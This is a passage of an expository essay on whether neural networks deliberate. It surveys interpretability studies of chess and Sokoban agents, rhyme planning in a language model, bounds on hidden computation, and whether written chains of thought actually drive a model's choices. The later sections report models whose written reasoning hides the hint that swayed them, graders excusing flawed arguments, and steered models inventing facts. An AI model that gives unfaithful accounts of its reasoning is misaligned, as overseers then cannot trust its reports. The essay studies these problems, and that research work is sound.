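Someone can accept all this and still recommend saying "compares preferences" until there is evidence that a system deliberates. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan similarly advised students of animal behaviour not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. The rule was useful when people readily credited dogs with understanding latches and locks.

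The advice is sound if the weaker description claims less. Suppose that only look-ahead counts as deliberation, and that there is a 30% chance the chess network has learned to look ahead internally. "The program picks the move with the highest score" is certain, because we can read the line of code that does it. "The program deliberates" has a 30% chance of being true. "The program *only* compares scores" has a 70% chance, so it is riskier than saying that the program compares scores. People who cannot inspect the layers are no more justified in denying that anything else happens there than in asserting it.

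Even "preference" may imply too much, since the scores are forecasts of winning. Wood and Rebera use a phrase that implies still less, saying that machines do not decide, choose or act, but merely "execute processes". The phrase is safe, but a brain also executes processes, so it does not identify what a machine lacks.

Which mistake is worse depends on who is listening, so no single word is the cautious choice for everyone. Wood and Rebera describe a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a guard who checks the video before acting. A guard who heard that the system had "deliberated" about the man might check less carefully. An operator who heard that a system "only compares options" might not expect it to work around an obstacle several steps ahead. And if a system's interests did count morally, saying that it "only compares options" would make them easier to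 overlook.

Writers can avoid the problem by saying that the program plays the move its network scores highest, and that nobody yet knows how the network arrives at most of its scores. Morgan later added that his rule does not exclude a higher process when there is independent evidence for one. For a neural network, that evidence has to come from experiments on its internal activity or on the text it writes.

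## What has been found inside networks that choose without written reasoning

A network that scores each option in a single pass might still work out the option's consequences before producing a score. Researchers have looked for this mainly in networks that play games, where they know the rules and can compute the best moves, so they can say in advance what a search would have to represent. If a chess network looks ahead, its layers should contain information about future moves, and its choice should depend on that information.

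### Probes and interventions

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a layer of the network contains a particular piece of information, such as where the player will move on their following turn. They run the network on thousands of positions, record the layer's activity, and train a simple classifier to predict the information from that activity. If the classifier also succeeds on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

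The classifier might be calculating the answer itself from a layer that has only passed the position along. To check, researchers train the same classifier on a network with random parameters, or on the raw input, and compare the results.

A probe can accurately read information from a network even if the network does not use it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports a possible case in Leela Chess Zero. Probes could read the opponent's coming replies from the network's layers, but changing the activity on the squares involved in those replies had no clear effect on the move the network chose.

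To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers intervene. They set part of the activity to zero, or use *activation patching*, the same swap of activity between positions that tests of causal abstraction rely on. They often measure the effect in log odds. A move with probability *p* has log odds of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An intervention that lowers the log odds by 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%, or one of 90% down to 67%.

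A weak effect does not prove that the information is unused, because a network may hold similar information in several layers. Lin and colleagues found three features, in different layers, that represent White's bishop controlling a certain square. Blocking this flow of information lowered the probability of a checkmating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they pushed against the features with twice the strength needed to cancel them, the probability fell to 0.7%, though a push that strong may also disturb other computations.

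### Chess programs with and without search

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts grandmaster-level chess programs by technique. Deep Blue and Stockfish rely on hand-written search algorithms. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a trained network with such a search, as AlphaGo did in Go. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that picks a move without search.

The combined programs use a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. One part of Leela's network gives each legal move a probability, and another estimates who will win. The search repeatedly follows a line of play to a new position and has the network evaluate it. It returns more often to moves that were given a high probability or led to good evaluations, and the program finally plays the move it has visited most. If look-ahead is deliberation, these programs deliberate, because the search is written into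 their code.

Ruoss and colleagues ran several programs with and without search in one tournament. The table gives their ratings.

| Program | No search, choosing by move probabilities | No search, choosing by estimated values | With 400 simulated lines of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network trained on Stockfish's estimates | – | 2299 | – |

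Search still adds a great deal. Leela with search is rated 440 points higher than its best version without search, so it would be expected to take about 93% of the available points in a match between them. But the networks without search are also strong, so something in them must do much of what search does.

Ruoss and colleagues' network earned a grandmaster-level rating against humans, but Stockfish's search chose some of its moves. The network sometimes failed to make progress in won positions, so the researchers added a rule for its online games. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also scored them that high, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. This happened only in games the network was already winning, so the search does not explain how the network reached those positions.

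They also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping its number of parameters fixed. It solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles with 2 layers and 79.5% with 8, and layers beyond that added little. A search needs steps in sequence, so a network that searches would be expected to gain from more layers. But many other computations also need several steps, and the network with 4 layers solved only 40.5%, fewer than with 2, which is hard to explain whether or not the network searches.

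Another of their comparisons is a problem for the stricter definition of deliberation, which requires a system to predict the result of each option. One version of their program makes each legal move on an internal board, has the network score the resulting position from the opponent's side, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. It therefore predicts the result of each option, but only one move ahead. The version in the three-move example never constructs the resulting position, yet it solved more puzzles (83.3% compared with 77.5%), largely because it had more training data. Under the stricter definition, the weaker program deliberates but it is unclear whether the stronger one does, although the only visible difference between them is whether the code or the network works out where the piece lands.

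Later work has strengthened the result about playing without search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up with a different training method and closed the gap to AlphaZero with search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a newer network from Leela's developers. It recognises a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into, and finds the only move that draws. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela developers' newer networks beat their own at a similar size with less computation.

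None of this establishes what happens in the networks' layers. All these programs still deliberate by Sourbut's loose definition, because they weight several candidates and act on the weights. If deliberating means comparing preferences, they also deliberate if their scores count as preferences. Deciding whether they meet the other definitions requires evidence about the process, or about behaviour that can't be predicted just from knowing that the program plays the highest-scoring move.

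### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for an internal search in the part of Leela's network that gives each move a probability. They switched off the external search that Leela normally runs. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter the activity for one square at a time. Components called *attention heads* carry information between squares.

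In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect the decision to move the knight, even though the knight does not go there.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. Such a change should have little effect on choices made by simple rules of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activity, one square at a time, with activity from the changed position.

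In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

One attention head also often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. About 1.5 million numbers control links like this one, and setting only this link's number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Blocking the heads that show what a piece could do after the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe could identify the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network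 with random parameters.

The probe shows that the network holds information about its future move, and the interventions show that its present choice depends on that information. Together, these are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need it, so the results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed.

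Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Predicting one good continuation means predicting a consequence, but the network may not have tested an alternative, so their result meets half of the stricter definition.

Cruz tested the other half with 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two good lines a probability of about 50%. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as expected if the prospects of both lines affected the choice. In longer puzzles, he also found that the fifth move had an effect, and weak signs that the seventh did.

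He says he cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. But pattern matching might be how the network looks ahead. If a learned pattern involves moves that have not yet been played, and changing one of those moves changes the network's choice, the network is using the pattern to predict consequences. People who define deliberation as testing alternatives by their consequences could count that as deliberation, provided that the network does it for more than one option.

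### What the candidate moves share

Lin and colleagues studied a newer Leela network and asked whether its top two moves depend on the same internal features. They took the 100 features with the most influence on each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features. It fell to 1.6% when Leela clearly favoured one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

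Features that supported the same move also affected one another much more than features that supported different moves. The network therefore seems to develop candidate moves largely in parallel and compare them at the end, when it turns their scores into probabilities. This resembles Sourbut's method of scoring each candidate separately. It also fits the view that deliberation is a comparison of preferences, although the appetites Hobbes described alternate rather than run in parallel.

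Their study of the checkmate that Leela ranked second is more relevant to reasons. White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because Black's rook does not defend that square. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks the squares the rook defends. When they copied its activity onto h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Several later features weakened or disappeared, including one that marks squares where the queen can give checkmate.

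Here the network's choice depends on its representation of a fact about the rook, a connection that the score of 0.62 alone did not show. People who drop Boghossian's taking condition and require only the right causal dependence between representations could count this as responding to a reason. They would still need to show that the representations belong to the system as a whole.

Boghossian could reply that the rook feature represents a fact about the board and the checkmate feature represents what the capture would achieve, but neither represents that the fact *supports* the capture. A defender of the network might ask what representing that support would add, given that the choice already changes with the fact. This experiment does not settle that old dispute about the taking condition.

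A consideration that influences a network's choice can also make that choice worse. Leela overrates one pawn in this position. When Lin and colleagues removed that pawn, the probability of the checkmating move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect.

### Solutions that later layers override

A network can also find the right move but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted a method that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, the solution to a puzzle often ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

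Look-ahead worked much as usual in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was the cause. They found that the late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety and less to attack. When they altered one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

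The late layers improve play overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped at the second-last layer was rated 1670, and the one that used every layer was rated 2268. Caution presumably helps in most positions but hurts in the rare ones where a sacrifice wins. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it played. A few lines of code that tried both moves and compared the resulting positions would have corrected nearly all these choices.

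These findings limit what we can conclude from finding look-ahead in a network. On the stricter definition, a forgotten puzzle looks like deliberation that did not control the action, as when a player works out a winning sacrifice and then loses her nerve. The case also fits Hobbes's account, since the last inclination before the move prevailed. On the view based on prediction, "it avoids risky moves" would describe the network better in these positions than "it works out what wins and plays it", even though the network does work out the winning move internally.

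Sandmann and colleagues ran causal tests on only one network, and they measured safety with terms from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match the network's own features. They cite similar cases in language models given misleading examples, where correct answers in the middle layers gave way to false ones. They also cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, without any general procedure. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the algorithm a person would use.

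### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence of a network forming and revising plans comes from a simpler game, Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error on eight-by-eight boards, without being given a model for predicting the effects of its moves.

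The researchers say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the results when it acts. To look for such plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

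The simplest probes read 32 numbers per square and chose among five answers, so they had only 160 parameters and could do little calculation of their own. They were far more accurate than probes trained on the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though the routes sometimes had a gap.

The arrows changed as the agent computed. In one example, they first traced a tempting route that would have failed, then a longer one that would have worked. In others, the agent extended a route forward from a box or backward from a target, or built several parts at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that runs from both ends in parallel, and say this method differs from the planning algorithms commonly used in reinforcement learning. When they changed the activity that encodes the arrows, they could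 steer the agent into carrying out a different plan. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

This agent deliberates, even by the stricter definition, if deliberation means generating and testing alternatives. The changing arrows suggest that it tested routes, and the interventions show that its plans affected what it did. The evidence of testing is the weakest because it rests on examples that the researchers interpreted. They also studied one agent on small boards where every move has a predictable result.

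The finding also weakens the case for calling model-free agents reactive. "Model-free" means that the designers didn't supply a model of the environment, but an agent can still learn to predict consequences during training. The agent in the two-room example only looked up stored values, but another model-free agent might work out where the lever leads.

Butlin could reasonably say that the Sokoban agent acts for reasons, since it uses predicted outcomes to choose. Dung could answer that the arrows don't show that the agent can reflect on or endorse its reasons. Describing the agent as planning does improve predictions, because an observer who knows the planned route can predict many moves at once, and how they will change if the researchers alter the route.

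### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a word before reaching it, even though language models produce one token at a time. The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit".

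When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the planned word affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. The model wrote no reasoning about the rhyme, and a reader could not tell from the couplet whether it had planned the ending.

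This meets the loose definition of deliberation, since the model had at least two candidate words and used one. The experiment did not show that it meets the stricter definition, which would require the model to work out how a line ending in "habit" would go, compare it with one ending in "rabbit", and prefer one of them. Rhyming with "grab it" counts in favour of both words, but someone who thinks deliberation requires reasons would need evidence that the model took the rhyme as a reason and did not just activate words with similar sounds.

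One approach is to ask whether a model can report what it represents. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied internal representations that a language model can put into words. These representations matter because a deliberator is required to have access to the considerations behind her choice, a requirement the chess network fails. A correct report would not show that a model has this access, because the model might guess the planned word from the first line as easily as a reader could. A better test would replace the model's internal representation of "rabbit" with that of "green" and check whether the choice and the report both change.

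### How much can happen before a readable word

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's *opaque serial depth* as the number of steps it can compute in sequence between readable tokens. Operations that run at the same time count as one step. Summing many numbers counts as several steps because each addition combines only two.

They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a parameter and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by parameters at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). The output needs another multiplication and the same kind of sum, for 3 steps. The total is:

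2 + 4 + 3 = 9

The same method gives a formula for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models that they analysed, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens:

depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*

At 32,768 tokens, this gives the earlier figure of 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps, because the model handles the extra tokens in parallel.

Other designs allow much more hidden computation. If a network passes its internal state from token to token, as recurrent networks do, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some proposed models feed their internal states back in as "thoughts" in place of written words. If nobody can read those states, a thousand of them would raise the bound roughly a thousandfold. A model with a permanent memory that nobody can read has no fixed bound, since it can store a result and continue from it later.

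The Sokoban agent is recurrent. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move, so it can keep working on a plan throughout a game. Leela's network has 15 layers and no such loop, which may be one reason Cruz found only weak signs of the seventh move.

A bound of this kind can rule out deliberation but cannot establish it. A search that needed 10,000 sequential steps could not run in one pass of a network limited to 4,490. A network with enough depth for the search might still use that depth for something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate upper limits, so the shortest computation that does the same job may need far fewer steps. The view based on prediction is the least affected, because it depends on what the system does and not on how many steps that took.

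The calculation also depends on judging which parts of the process people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat written tokens as readable because models learn to use words largely by imitating people. They warn that this may become less true if developers train models more heavily to solve problems in whatever way works.

### A pathway called "deliberation"

Sometimes part of a network is called "deliberation" because its designer gave it that name. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) describes a small network with an "intuition" pathway and a "deliberation" pathway, inspired by a psychological theory of how people reason. Anthony trained it to predict how people answer 64 classic syllogisms, such as "All A are B; all B are C; what follows?" For each syllogism, the network estimates what share of people will give each of nine responses.

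Both pathways receive the syllogism and compute their predictions separately. The deliberation pathway does not examine or revise the intuition pathway's answer. It computes five small internal states and combines them with learned weights. The intuition pathway is weaker by design, with 165 parameters compared with the deliberation pathway's 470.

On syllogisms not used in training, the deliberation pathway's predictions correlated more closely with people's answers, at 0.82 compared with 0.73. The difference in size may not fully explain this, because an ordinary network with 2,505 parameters reached only 0.71. But the deliberation pathway's lead over that network was not statistically reliable.

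None of the four views would say the network deliberates merely because part of it is called "deliberation". The network predicts how other people will answer and does not decide what to do. It might learn that people often reject a conclusion after thinking of a counterexample, and predict this accurately, without looking for a counterexample itself. Anthony describes "intuition" and "deliberation" as labels for parts of the architecture, and does not claim that the network builds alternative models of a problem or revises its conclusions.

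## Whether written chains of thought make the decision

In the three-move example, a language model writes that a queen check spoils the first move, then names the second. This text might be the whole deliberation, only part of a process that happens mainly inside the network, or a justification for a move the network had already selected before writing.

We can tell these possibilities apart by separating three properties the text might have. It is *valid* if its steps are true of the position and support the conclusion. It is *faithful* if it correctly reports what led the model to its choice. It is *causal* if the choice depends on it, so that a different text would have led to a different move.

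A text can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the network's layers detect the queen check and rule out the first move, and the model then writes that the check rules it out. The text is valid and faithful, but it isn't causal if the model would have named the second move anyway. If the model instead misreads the board, writes that the first move allows a bishop check, and avoids the move because it wrote this, the text is causal but invalid. Even a row of dots can be causal. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could serve in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots don't describe any reasoning, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute.

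### Valid steps and correct answers

The case for looking to the text starts from the limits of a single forward pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a kind of search. A system starts from an input *x*, moves through a series of states, and stops at the first state that passes a test:

*s*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)(*s*(*t*−1)), stopping at the smallest *k* for which *H*(*x*, *s*(*k*)) = 1

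Here *f*(*t*) is the step the system takes at time *t*, and *H* equals 1 when the search has reached its goal. The system uses what it has found so far to pick each step and decide when to stop. Because a single pass has a fixed depth, Nwadike and colleagues expect such a search to run through the text a model writes. They conclude that researchers should assess the faithfulness and validity of that text as well as the final answer.

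They identify where a long search would have to happen. Leela's network can look a few moves ahead without producing any text. Only experiments can establish whether a particular text records a search.

Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran such experiments on transformers they trained from scratch. A formal solver supplied the solutions and the steps towards them, so the researchers could check every step a trained model wrote. Models trained to write the steps were much more accurate than models trained on the solutions alone. But models trained only on correct steps still wrote invalid ones on the way to correct solutions. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the steps more valid.

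The length of the text was also largely unrelated to how much computation a problem required. This counts against describing these models as searching in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, because a search should usually take longer when the goal is harder to reach.

These models learned from a solver's output, not from human writing, so they may differ from a chatbot. The results prove that intermediate tokens can help without meaning anything. But a model trained on irrelevant steps had no chance to learn to use their meaning, so its success leaves open whether a model trained on relevant steps ignores them.

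Frontier models are good at mathematics but surprisingly poor at telling whether someone else's steps are valid. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted one, removed a premise from the question, or had a language model write a circular argument. They asked nine reasoning models to grade the results. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4% of the damaged solutions, while GPT-5 marked down 51.6% and the older o1 only 25.2%. In a comparison on easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% and marked down 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

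In one problem, Jeff has twice as many toy cars as trucks, and 60 vehicles in all. The circular solution is that there must be 20 trucks because 20 makes the collection come out right, and it cites several invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

Sun and colleagues found from the graders' chains of thought that many models solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaws. In four open-weight models, the researchers replaced the internal activity for a valid final answer with activity for an invalid one. This changed a substantial share of the verdicts, so the answer was influencing how the models assessed the steps.

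A competent reader can sometimes supply a missing step, and people did little better than chance on solutions that had one. The bias still matters for deliberation, because Korsgaard's deliberator has to ask whether a consideration really is a reason. A model that accepts an argument because it accepts the conclusion is likely to accept weak arguments for its own choices too.

### Choices that probes can read before the text begins

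If a written chain of thought only justifies a choice, the model should have made that choice before it started writing. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early choices when models decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They studied two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from the When2Call and BFCL collections. For each request, they recorded the network's activity just before it wrote its first token of reasoning. They then trained a probe to predict from this activity whether the model would call a tool.

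They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool higher than one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The early probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its predictions agreed more than 80% of the time with those of a probe applied at the end of the reasoning.

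To test whether this activity affects the choice, the researchers computed the difference between the average activity before tool calls and the average before other responses. They added this difference to the model's activity to encourage tool calls and subtracted it to discourage them. The table shows the share of 100 requests on which the model reversed its original choice when they applied this change at the greatest strength they tried.

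| Model and collection | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure at this strength is 11%. When the researchers used a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, no choices changed, so not every disturbance of similar size produces the effect.

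In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it cannot play music. Under the intervention, it writes about the same obstacle, but then writes that the user must need the volume set, and sets it to 100. Two other language models judged how the texts had changed. When the intervention made Qwen3-4B add a tool call on When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases and found invented facts, settings or intentions in 53 of them. The texts were less smooth when the intervention made a model abandon a tool call. For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, the judges agreed on 39 such cases, and in 24 of them the text wavered between the options.

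The reversals show that activity of this kind influences the choice. They do not show that the state before the first token had already fixed the choice, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept up the intervention while the model was writing. Qwen3-4B was also easier to influence when it wrote out its reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest push towards tools reversed 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without. One explanation is that the intervention had more tokens to act on. Another is that each altered sentence influenced the next, in which case the text was helping to produce the choice.

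An early probe may also be detecting features of the question rather than a decision by the model. Some When2Call requests include no tools, so anyone could predict from the request that the model would not call one, even if it had not decided anything.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. They called the reasoning *motivated* when the model switched to the hinted answer, and they excluded cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Probes applied just before the written reasoning began predicted which runs would become motivated, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of separating these switches from answers that would have matched the hint anyway, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading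 all the written reasoning.

They also tracked the hint through the reasoning of Qwen3-8B on one set of questions. A probe identified the hinted answer with 99% accuracy at the start, close to 25% (chance) in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may work on the question for a while and then return to the hint.

An AUROC of 0.65 indicates weak prediction, and Mirtaheri and Belkin did not intervene on the activity, so they cannot say whether it caused the switch. Following a hint can also be reasonable. An expert's opinion is evidence for an answer, and a person who changed her mind because of it might still be deliberating. The fault in these cases is in the model's report of its reasoning, which gives other grounds for the answer.

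In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a question with no hint in it. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs under various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Reasoning helped only a little. The model answered correctly in 9 of the 105 runs with reasoning and 1 of the 105 without it. In one run, the model's text briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, then recommended walking without following this up.

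Jo then used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's internal activity. The oracle reported, from activity just before the recommendation, that the model would say "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended with "drive". It gave this answer only 17% of the time on unrelated prompts. Perhaps the model usually favours the wrong answer at first, and its reasoning occasionally reverses this.

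Jo calls this evidence preliminary, and the oracle's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. Even when its input included the written recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in only 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked openly what the answer would be. It succeeded in 11 when Jo asked whether the answer would be "walk" or "drive". In the six runs that ended with "drive", it reported "drive" in only three while the model was writing that recommendation. So the oracle may answer "walk" too readily about anything related to this question. A fairer baseline would use other questions about walking and driving.

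### Choices that become readable late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B, which Jo also studied. In their task, an assistant follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe did about as badly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end.

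They also trained a version of the model to give its decision at once. A probe could predict this version's decision before any output with an AUROC of 0.997. So a network of this design can decide immediately, and the ordinary model apparently does not when it reasons first. But the two versions were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing.

The conversations contained five kinds of gap that an assistant might fill, such as a factual error or an unexplained concept. A probe identified the kind of gap more accurately before the reasoning (51% of the time) than after it (34%). Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first registers what kind of situation it is in, then works out what to do while it writes.

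The early readings came from conversations shortened to three lines. In full conversations, the researchers found a modest early signal that the words alone did not explain. The jump at the end is also hard to interpret, because by then the network has written its explanation and is about to output its decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon tested this last problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). A text that weighs several options names them along the way. Just before it names one, the network's activity must contain the information needed to produce that name, and a probe might detect this instead of a decision. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers. In runs that ended with the right answer, they examined the point just before the text first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. A probe for the candidate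 about to be named was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe of the same design for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, when guessing would give 18.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time.

In the Qwen runs, the final answer became readable just as the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

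Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on general-knowledge questions and used a more powerful probe with access to all the model's activity up to a given point. In one layer, this probe beat its baseline by 23 percentage points at predicting the option about to appear, and by 63 points at predicting the final answer. It could predict the final answer well before the text mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model answered wrongly, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting the model's answer rather than computing the correct one.

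Nobody knows why the two experiments gave different results, since the model, the task, the probe and the positions all changed between them. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task, but some of the probes failed to train. In another of their experiments, on a DeepSeek model, a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 42.6% when it should have scored about 33%, because models tend to discuss options in order. They do not count that experiment as evidence. They also tried to change the final answer by intervening at the point where the model writes it, but none of 400 answers changed, so that method could not show what causes an answer.

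In a last, exploratory experiment on the logic puzzles, the researchers swapped in activity from just before the text named a different candidate. The model then named that candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This suggests that mentioning an option can be separate from deciding on it, although the researchers had not set in advance how large an effect on the answer would count.

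Their warning applies to Mendi and Bent's figure of 0.976, which was measured just before the model output its decision. That study's stronger evidence is that the probe could read little for three-quarters of the text. The warning applies less to the tool-calling probes, because they were applied when the model was about to begin its reasoning, not name an action.

### What happens when researchers change the text

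Probes cannot establish that the text causes the choice, so some researchers alter the text. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that makes driving decisions from images of the road. They replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version and left the images unchanged. Its navigation score, which falls with both missed correct choices and wrong ones, dropped from 72.14% to 11.84%. The researchers also trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. These did better than models that reasoned first or wrote no reasoning, though the difference in training makes it hard to say why.

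The text in the driving experiment clearly affected the model's decision, but that does not make the model a good deliberator. A driver who looked straight at a barrier and still turned into the closed road because of a false sentence in her notes would be giving her notes too much weight.

Deleting text is a crude test of the reasoning's effect. When Mendi and Bent removed the second half of the reasoning, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. Without reasoning, this model chooses to speak almost every time, so part of the change comes from disrupting its usual format. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of what the content of the first half contributes. This difference is modest, but too large to be explained by sampling error.

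Quanta Magazine describes work by Weiyan Shi and colleagues, who found that 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on models' answers to mathematics questions. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer even when many of its steps barely do. People's notes on a hard problem also contain false starts and repetition around the few lines that matter.

### The dispute over calling it thinking

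Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind *Beyond Semantics*, objects to calling these tokens thinking. In 2026 his group presented a position paper called *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* He told Quanta Magazine that he regards the tokens as "mumblings". He hypothesizes that a model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the tokens make a useful continuation more likely, as muttering related words can help a person remember something.

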